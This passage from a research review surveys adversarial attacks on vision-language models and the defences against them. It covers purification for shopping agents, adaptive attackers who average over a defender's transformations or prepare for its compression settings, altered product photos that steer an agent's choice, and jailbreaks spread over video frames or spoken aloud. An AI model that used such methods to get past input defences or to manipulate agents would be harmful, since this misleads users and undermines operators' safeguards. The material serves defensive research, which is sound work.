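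*PDA* (2026) rewords the user's question several times, splits each version into smaller questions and combines the answers. In its examples, the attack made a model wrongly answer what type of soup was in a picture or whether a scene was in daylight, but the model still answered most of the reworded questions correctly. The defence can work if the attack depends on the wording of the question. It is unlikely to help with a picture like the altered death cap, which the encoder represented as an edible mushroom, because the model would use the same wrong representation to answer every version of the question.

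### Comparing answers across altered copies

An operator can also run the model on several altered copies of a picture and check whether its answers agree. *VALD* (2026) does this in stages:

1. Transform the picture in several ways and have a model describe each version.
2. Measure how much the descriptions differ in meaning.
3. If they differ enough to suggest an attack, pass the descriptions to a large language model, which keeps the details that several of them confirm and drops the rest.

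The last step uses only text, and only for suspicious pictures, so most users don't have to wait for it.

However, disagreement between answers is a noisy sign of an attack. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* that models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their answers when a picture moved by a few pixels or a question was harmlessly reworded. An operator who treated every such change as an attack would raise many false alarms. But answers that stayed the same were much more likely to be correct, so the check has some value even when nobody is attacking.

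Agreement among the altered copies doesn't prove that a picture is safe either. An attacker who knows roughly which transformations the operator uses can average over them, as in EOT, until the copies all produce the same wrong answer. The attack that defeated ATAC worked in much the same way.

### Cleaning the pages that an agent reads

Attacks matter more for agents that use the web, because strangers supply much of their input and one altered product photo can change what an agent buys. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, built an agent on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, and asked it to choose a named product from five on a shop page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product so that the agent would pick it. The attack budget of 64/255 made the changes easy to see, but people could still recognise the products. Some attacks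 were also built to survive the compression and resizing that pictures undergo on the web. Without a defence, at least one attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds noise to the page, with more in the parts the model attends to most, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The table shows how often the agent still chose the right product.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who knows it |
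|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Light random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion with one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Light noise did much worse here than one would expect from Malik and colleagues' results. The attacker's budget was eight times as large, which probably explains most of the difference, though the models and tasks also differed.

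The last row looks very good, but it is based on only 60 pages, and Lin and colleagues treat all the results for informed attackers as upper bounds. They computed exact gradients through the diffusion model, which avoids the mistake that made DiffPure look more robust than it was, but they normally ran the attack for only 60 steps, with two noise draws per step. When they ran it for 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy with the single noise level fell from 95% to 80%. The four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer lost only 2.5 points in the same check, which they didn't run on the version with more noise.

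SSNI, a purifier that estimates how much noise each picture needs, kept 56.7% accuracy against the unaware attacker, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. SSNI added hardly any extra noise because it did not distinguish the attacker's smooth, broad changes from ordinary content. DiffCAP, from *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), adds noise until the picture's vector settles and then denoises. It kept only 30.0% on these pages. On photographs containing text, attacked with a budget of 8/255, it kept 60.6%, compared with 22.8% for no defence.

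### Why full-size pages are harder to clean

The diffusion model in these tests works on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, but a shop page of 960 by 540 has about eight times as many pixels. Shrinking the page makes small print unreadable. On TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in photographs, shrinking each picture before cleaning lowered the vision-language model's accuracy by 35.7 points even without an attack. Lin and colleagues therefore cut the picture into overlapping tiles, clean each at full size and rejoin them.

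This is slower, and the random cleaning still damages some letters. A typical single run lowered the TextVQA score by 10.8 points. The runs didn't all fail on the same questions, so a majority vote over 20 runs reduced the loss to 4.0 points. Each run took 1.4 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so the vote took about 28 seconds. A single run of the original 200-step version of Divide-and-Conquer took 64 seconds. An agent that looks at dozens of pages for one task would face this delay on every page.

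Small photographs are also easier to purify because the object usually fills the frame, so a purifier can redraw the fine detail and leave the overall shape. On a page, the right decision may depend on one product photo or a few strokes of text, and those are the parts an attacker wants to change. Lin and colleagues found that half of the attacks succeeded when the attacker could alter only the text in a photograph, compared with 5% when the attacker could alter only an equally large area without text. A defender can't avoid the damage by cleaning only the unimportant parts. Cleaning just the product photos reduced accuracy about as much as cleaning the whole page.

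### Which attackers these defences stop

The easiest attacker to stop is one who reuses images made against a public model and doesn't account for any processing they go through before reaching the target model. Noise, compression and most of the CLIP defences help against this attacker, at least when the adversarial changes are small.

Some attackers fall between this one and a fully informed one because they guess that the defender will process the image. Lin and colleagues tested this case on TextVQA with attacks built to survive a range of JPEG qualities. Compression at quality 20, which was outside that range, left accuracy at 70.6%. When they added an attack that also covered quality 20, accuracy fell to 58.5%. The attacker didn't need to know which setting the defender used, only to prepare for more of them. On the shop pages, attacks prepared this way defeated light noise and mild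 compression most of the time, but with diffusion purification the agent was still right on more than 80% of pages.

Attackers who know the defence and can run it themselves get past nearly all the methods that need little compute. This threat is realistic because many purifiers and the models behind them are public. Of the defences here, only diffusion purification kept accuracy above 50% against such an attacker, and that result comes from one research group's tests on a single task.

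## Why has multimodal robustness been studied less?

Multimodal robustness has probably been studied less mainly because capable multimodal models are recent and because people defending vision-language models worked on jailbreaks first. Other factors, such as the lack of a standard test, better explain why results are hard to compare than why there is less research. The gap has narrowed quickly since 2023 for images combined with text, but there is still little work on audio and video.

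### How large is the gap?

In December 2023, Wu and colleagues warned of a "scarcity of approaches tailored for multi-modality scenarios". Their survey of defences covered only image classification. The one multimodal defence they cited, CleanCLIP, protects CLIP against poisoned training data, not altered inputs.

*Safety at Scale* (2025) reviews 574 papers on the safety of large models, of which 60% concern attacks and 40% defences. To measure the gap, the table counts the methods the review lists for several kinds of model. Vision transformers are image networks that divide a picture into patches, and Segment Anything is an image model that outlines objects.

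| Model and type of attack | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, adversarial examples | 17 | 13 |
| Segment Anything, adversarial examples | 9 | 2 |
| CLIP-type models, adversarial examples | 15 | 16 |
| Vision-language models, adversarial examples | 12 | 0 |
| Vision-language models, jailbreaks | 12 | 9 |

The zero in the table means that the survey lists no defence designed mainly to protect a complete vision-language model from adversarial examples. This exaggerates the gap, because the survey classes FARE under CLIP-type models although its designers tested it in LLaVA. But the table also understates the gap, because it leaves out most of the older work on image classifiers. *VanillaBench* alone compares 186 robust classifiers, while Malik and colleagues had only a handful of robust encoders to compare in LLaVA.

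Defences against changes to both inputs at once are rarer still. *Safety at Scale* describes only two of the 16 defences for CLIP-type models, VILLA and MMCoA, as training against changes to both the picture and the text. Attackers have also concentrated on pictures. The survey labels 10 of the 12 attacks on vision-language models as purely visual.

The best figures for sound and video come from *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), which analyses 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and weaknesses. Of these, 58 involved images or video, nine involved audio and four were specifically about video. The survey leaves out multimodal systems without a language model, such as fusion models that combine sound and pictures, so these numbers don't cover all research on audio. Researchers had already studied attacks on speech recognisers extensively,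 but research on sound and video as inputs to a larger model is scarce.

The same survey discusses 23 works on defences, but these are representative examples, so 23 to 65 is not a fair ratio of defences to attacks.

### How far has it closed?

Only four of the 16 CLIP-type defences listed in *Safety at Scale* existed by the end of 2023, when Wu and colleagues wrote. The other 12 date from 2024 or 2025. The list omits ΔCLIP, TRAG and most of the run-time defences for CLIP, so the current total is considerably higher.

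Defences have also kept up with attacks in robotics. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) collected studies of robots and similar systems controlled by large models:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 30 |
| Defences | 0 | 3 | 8 | 27 | 23 |

The collection lists 58 attacks and 61 defences, more than four fifths of them from 2025 or 2026. Of these, 25 attacks and 24 defences concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and instructions into movements. However, the collection also covers jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training). It shows that people are working on the security of these models, but not how many of the defences would stop an altered picture.

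### Ten explanations, ranked

The table ranks ten possible causes of the gap by strength of evidence. A good explanation should apply more to the neglected areas than to the well-studied ones. For example, a difficulty that affects jailbreak research equally can't explain why there are more jailbreak defences.

| | Explanation | What researchers document | What is inferred | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
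| 1 | Capable multimodal models came later | Dates of models, attacks and defences | That age matters more than the number of inputs | Strong |
| 2 | Attention went to jailbreaks | Nine jailbreak defences, none for adversarial examples | That altered images seemed a curiosity | Fairly strong |
| 3 | Defending the encoder looked sufficient | Robust encoders also protect complete models | That this discouraged other work | Moderate |
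| 4 | Adversarial training costs too much | Few attempts at full scale, with cost given as the reason | That cost also held back other defences | Moderate |
| 5 | There is no agreed joint budget | Incompatible threat models | That this discouraged joint tests | Moderate |
| 6 | Open-ended answers are hard to score | No fully reliable way to judge success | That this deterred researchers | Limited |
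| 7 | There is no common leaderboard | Scattered datasets and models | That a leaderboard would have attracted more work | Limited |
| 8 | Vision and language researchers worked apart | Separate methods and surveys | The effect of separate conferences | Limited |
| 9 | Leading models are closed | Mostly black-box attack studies | That closed weights deterred defenders | Weak |
| 10 | Extra inputs were expected to help | Some researchers expected it | That they therefore saw no need for defences | Weak |

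### Recent models

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images for deep networks in 2013, and Mądry and colleagues published PGD training in 2017. LLaVA appeared only in 2023, and the earliest attacks on vision-language models that *Safety at Scale* covers are from the same year. The defence FARE followed in 2024. Relative to when the models appeared, defences for vision-language models came sooner than defences for image classifiers did, partly because defenders could adapt existing methods.

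Segment Anything is an image model that also appeared in 2023. The survey lists nine attacks on it and only two defences, a ratio closer to that of vision-language models than to that of vision transformers. These counts are small, but they suggest that the number of inputs is not the main obstacle and that defences lag behind attacks on any new type of model.

The field's age doesn't fully explain why multimodal robustness has been studied less. In 2020, researchers tested fusion models for road scenes, and VILLA applied adversarial training to models of pictures and text. Researchers tested fusion models for sound and pictures in 2021. These studies came early enough to start a large field, but relatively few people followed them up. Age also can't explain why vision-language models have nine defences against jailbreaks and none against other adversarial inputs, since both kinds of attack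 target the same models.

### The pull of jailbreaks

Researchers have shown about equal interest in the two types of attack, so the imbalance is mainly in defences. *Safety at Scale* lists 12 attacks of each type on vision-language models. Jain, Arık and Thakur classify 20 works as attacks on the correctness of a model's answers and 21 as attacks on its safety rules.

One likely reason is that jailbreak defenders could build on existing safety training. The defence ECSO, for example, needs no further training. It converts an unsafe picture into a written description, which lets the language model recognise the problem because it has already learned to refuse harmful written requests.

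The same trick fails when an attack makes the model misidentify what is in the picture, as with the altered death cap, because the written description will probably contain the same mistake. Jailbreak defences may therefore have been easier to produce, as well as more urgent for companies worried about harmful answers.

Neither survey documents that researchers dismissed altered images as a curiosity, so this explanation is a guess about motives. The equal number of attacks is some evidence against it. In any case, the successful attacks on commercial models in 2026 have made altered images hard to dismiss.

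### Was a robust encoder enough?

Most vision-language models use a CLIP-type encoder, so defending the encoder, as FARE does, can protect many of them. *Safety at Scale* recommends adversarially pretrained models as a starting point for other research. Researchers who wanted to protect LLaVA from altered images therefore had good reason to work on CLIP.

Later results mostly justify this choice, because most of LLaVA's robustness came from the encoder. The gap between 16 defences and zero therefore partly reflects a sensible division of labour.

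However, the encoder can't protect the model from altered questions, and it doesn't control how much the language model relies on the picture or the text. Jain, Arık and Thakur cite evidence that several vision-language models rely too heavily on text. An attacker who can change the words may then succeed even if the encoder represents the picture correctly. Researchers who test only altered pictures would miss this weakness.

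### The cost of training

The explanation researchers state most directly is the cost of adversarial training. *Safety at Scale* calls this cost "prohibitively high" for models trained on data from the whole web and highlights only two attempts. VILLA saved computation by altering the embeddings of pictures and words, instead of the pixels and words themselves, and by borrowing the FreeLB method from text defences. AdvXL began with small pictures and weak attacks and used full-size pictures and stronger attacks only at the end.

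But only two of the 13 defences that the survey lists for vision transformers use adversarial training, and the survey again attributes this to the amount of computation required. The other 11 detect attacks, clean the picture or change the network's design. So the need for heavy computation seems to affect the kind of defence that people develop more than the number of defences.

Likewise, 12 of the 16 CLIP-type defences tune a prompt or fine-tune an existing encoder, which takes far less computation than adversarial pretraining. University groups have enough computing power for this, as FARE and TRAG showed, so computing requirements can't be the main reason for a shortage of such methods.

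Video is probably a different matter. A clip of 16 frames contains 16 times as many pixels as one picture of the same size. If the work grows in proportion, adversarial training with three attack steps takes

16 × (3 + 1) = 64

times as much computation per clip as ordinary training takes per picture. This is a rough estimate, since designers can skip frames or share work between them. But it shows how a cost that is manageable for pictures could become a serious obstacle for video, where little research exists.

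### One picture and one question under three budgets

With several inputs, researchers usually give each its own limit. Jain, Arık and Thakur write this as

‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ for each modality i

where δᵢ is the change to input i and εᵢ is its budget. The formula doesn't say how a budget for pixels should compare with a budget for words. Researchers have to choose both, and their choices can decide which of two models appears more robust.

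Suppose models A and B receive a photograph of a kitchen and the question "Is the stove on?" The stove is on, and both models prefer "yes" to "no" by a margin of 1. For model A, the worst change to the picture lowers the margin by 0.4 at 4/255 and by 0.8 at 8/255, and the worst change to one word lowers it by 0.7. For model B, the three figures are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.1. If the effects simply add up, the remaining margins are:

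| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 8/255, question fixed | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Picture 4/255, one word | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Picture 8/255, one word | −0.5 | −0.3 |

A model answers wrongly if its margin is negative. Only model A withstands the first attacker, only model B the second, and neither the third. These numbers are invented, and real changes can reinforce or cancel each other, as the Co-Attack experiments showed. But the problem would remain even if researchers could find the worst change exactly.

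Researchers would also have to agree on which one-word changes to permit. Replacing "stove" with "cooker" keeps the meaning, while replacing "on" with "off" reverses the right answer. A limit on the share of words changed doesn't work well either. The benchmark of text defences allowed changes to 30% of the words in a news item but only 10% in a film review. In a four-word question, the first limit permits one change and the second permits none.

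The picture can affect whether a change of wording is harmless. "What is the dog doing?" and "What is the animal doing?" mean nearly the same thing if the picture shows only a dog. If it shows a dog sleeping and a cat eating, the second question has two reasonable answers. The sentence encoders that text researchers use to check similarity don't process the picture, so they can't detect this difference.

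Current studies differ in all these respects. In *VisInject* (2026), the attacker can change the picture by up to 16/255 but can't change the question, because the user writes it. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, argue that a proper evaluation requires changing both. They used one substitute model to alter pictures and text together, which did more damage than earlier attacks on one or both inputs. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) defines the attacker's task as altering the images "and/or" the texts.

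Even for pictures alone, some researchers reject a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. *VIP* (2025) altered pictures to hide information from vision-language models and set no such limit in its main experiments. The resulting pictures had higher image quality than those made with a limit of 0.2, or 51/255. *VIP* attributes this to texture, because the same change is much easier to notice in a uniform area than in a detailed one. A single limit for every pixel can therefore allow visible changes in uniform areas while ruling out invisible ones in detailed areas.

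Some of this variety is legitimate because attackers control different inputs. An attacker controls only the picture when a user types a question about an image from the web, but controls both the photograph and the description when writing a product page that an agent will read. A single joint budget would suit one of these situations better than the other. Researchers could instead report accuracy for several combinations, such as a text budget of zero, one or two words at each of three pixel budgets, so that readers could look up the result for the relevant attacker.

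The lack of a joint budget is a good explanation for why joint tests are few and hard to compare. It explains less of the overall gap, because researchers who attack text have never fully agreed on a budget either, and there is still a large literature on text defences.

### Scoring answers

An image classifier outputs one class, so it is either right or wrong. A vision-language model can describe the same picture correctly in many ways. Suppose it normally describes a photograph as "a dog running on a beach". After four different attacks, it outputs:

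- "a dog running on sand"
- "an animal near water"
- "a cat running on a beach"
- "a dog running on a beach", followed by an advertisement that the attacker chose

An evaluator who counts any changed wording would report four successes. Counting only false statements about the scene would give one success, the cat, and counting only the attacker's message would also give one, the advertisement.

*VisInject* separates two of these effects by measuring how much an attack changes the model's answer and whether it inserts the attacker's chosen phrase. Its definition of insertion is deliberately literal, so a reply that only suggests the attacker's message doesn't count. When a study combines both effects in one success rate, readers can't tell whether an attack controlled the model's answer or only disrupted it.

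*Safety at Scale* considers a perfect automatic judge unattainable. It suggests testing models on tasks with a limited set of actions, as some tests of agents do. Lin and colleagues' tests with shop pages limited the actions in this way.

The difficulty of scoring open-ended answers is a weak explanation for the gap. Jailbreaks also produce open-ended answers, which judges sometimes score wrongly, yet *Safety at Scale* finds that jailbreak defences received more attention than any other kind. Researchers can also avoid the problem by asking questions with short answers or by scoring captions with established metrics. Difficult scoring makes results less reliable, but it evidently doesn't keep researchers away from topics they consider important.

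### No common test

*Safety at Scale* lists 17 attacks on vision transformers, all tested on ImageNet. The 12 attacks it lists on vision-language models were tested on 19 datasets in total. Eight of the 12 were tested on COCO, but no two were tested on the same set of models. Some variety is natural because these models can do many tasks, but it leaves few results that researchers can compare directly.

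Budgets also vary, from 1/255 to 64/255 in tests of defences for CLIP and vision-language models. Even with the same dataset and budget, results are comparable only if the attacks are equally strong, as the two very different caption scores for FARE at the same budget showed. RobustBench largely solves this problem for image classifiers by running AutoAttack on every model, but vision-language models have no equally established equivalent. There are shared collections for jailbreaks, such as JailBreakV-28K, which contains both text and image attacks.

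The lack of a leaderboard for multimodal robustness is more likely a result of the field being young than a cause of its small size. AutoAttack, a standard test that improved the quality of the evidence on image classifiers, appeared in 2020, after adversarial training had attracted a great deal of work. Croce and Hein could test 49 published models with it because so many defences already existed.

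A multimodal leaderboard would also need regular updates. *Safety at Scale* warns that fixed safety tests create a false sense of security, because both developers and attackers can access them for years. A fixed attack can also make a weak defence look strong, as happened with ATAC.

### Separate research communities

Vision and language researchers developed different attacks and tools, and surveys often covered only one of the two fields. Wu and colleagues reviewed defences for image classification, and Goyal and colleagues reviewed defences for text.

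Wu and colleagues thought that defences designed for one modality might not generalise, because pictures, text and sound differ so much. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* similarly argues that multimodal models impose constraints which frameworks from single-modality research don't capture. Both statements describe a technical separation, but they don't measure how many projects never happened because researchers attended different conferences or had different colleagues.

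MMCoA suggests that the technical barrier was not very high. It trains CLIP on images altered with PGD and texts altered with BERT-Attack, an established method from each field. VILLA had borrowed from a text defence earlier. But combining existing methods does not explain how a weakness in one modality affects the processing of another, which *Safety at Scale* describes as poorly understood.

### Closed models

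Outsiders can't retrain a model whose weights are private or run white-box tests on it. The threat models that researchers choose reflect this. Jain, Arık and Thakur analysed 65 works, of which 36 assume a black-box attacker and only 16 a white-box attacker. Another four assume partial access, such as knowledge of the image encoder, and nine use several threat models.

Little is known about the robustness of leading commercial models, partly because their weights are private. Researchers can prove that such a model is vulnerable with a black-box attack, but if the attack fails, they learn little about how well the model would withstand the strongest attack.

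Private weights don't explain why researchers have developed fewer defences for multimodal models in general. The leading text models are just as closed, so if closed models were the main obstacle, they should have held back work on text defences about as much. Yet *Safety at Scale* names language models among the most studied. Anyone can also download a multimodal model such as LLaVA or Qwen3-VL-8B and test a defence on it.

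### The hope that extra inputs would help

People understandably expected a second input to make a model more robust, and some papers say so. Those who held this view often tested it, and in such cases it led to research on multimodal robustness. Tian and Xu, for example, studied whether it held for sound and pictures, and found that it mostly did not.

A designer who assumed the benefit existed might have run no tests, and that decision would not appear in published work, so this explanation is hard to rule out but there is also almost no evidence for it.

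### Is image-text robustness still neglected?

There is a good case that multimodal robustness isn't understudied. *Safety at Scale* lists more defences than attacks for CLIP-type models, and more defences for them than for vision transformers. Researchers have since trained robust encoders on billions of images and tested them in complete vision-language models. It was fair to call these models' robustness to altered images neglected in 2023, but it no longer is.

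However, the number of methods does not measure how well they work. Several run-time defences for CLIP failed under adaptive attacks, as many early defences for image classifiers had, and others have never been tested against such attacks. Carefully testing existing image-text defences would probably be more useful now than developing new ones.

Certified defences are scarce. Of the 16 CLIP-type defences, *Safety at Scale* describes only one, PromptSmooth, as certified. It adapts medical image-text models to random noise so that they classify noisy images accurately enough for a certificate. MMCert covers several modalities at once. Neither method gives a proof for the free-form answers of a large vision-language model.

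The case that robustness has been neglected is strongest for audio and video. According to Jain, Arık and Thakur, safety training is usually strongest for text, and harmful requests often succeed in tests of audio models when they are spoken. Changing the language or accent can raise the success rate further. For video, they describe attacks that alter only a few frames, chosen by how objects move, and jailbreaks that spread harmful content over many frames so that no single frame reveals it. A defence that checks each frame separately could miss these jailbreaks.
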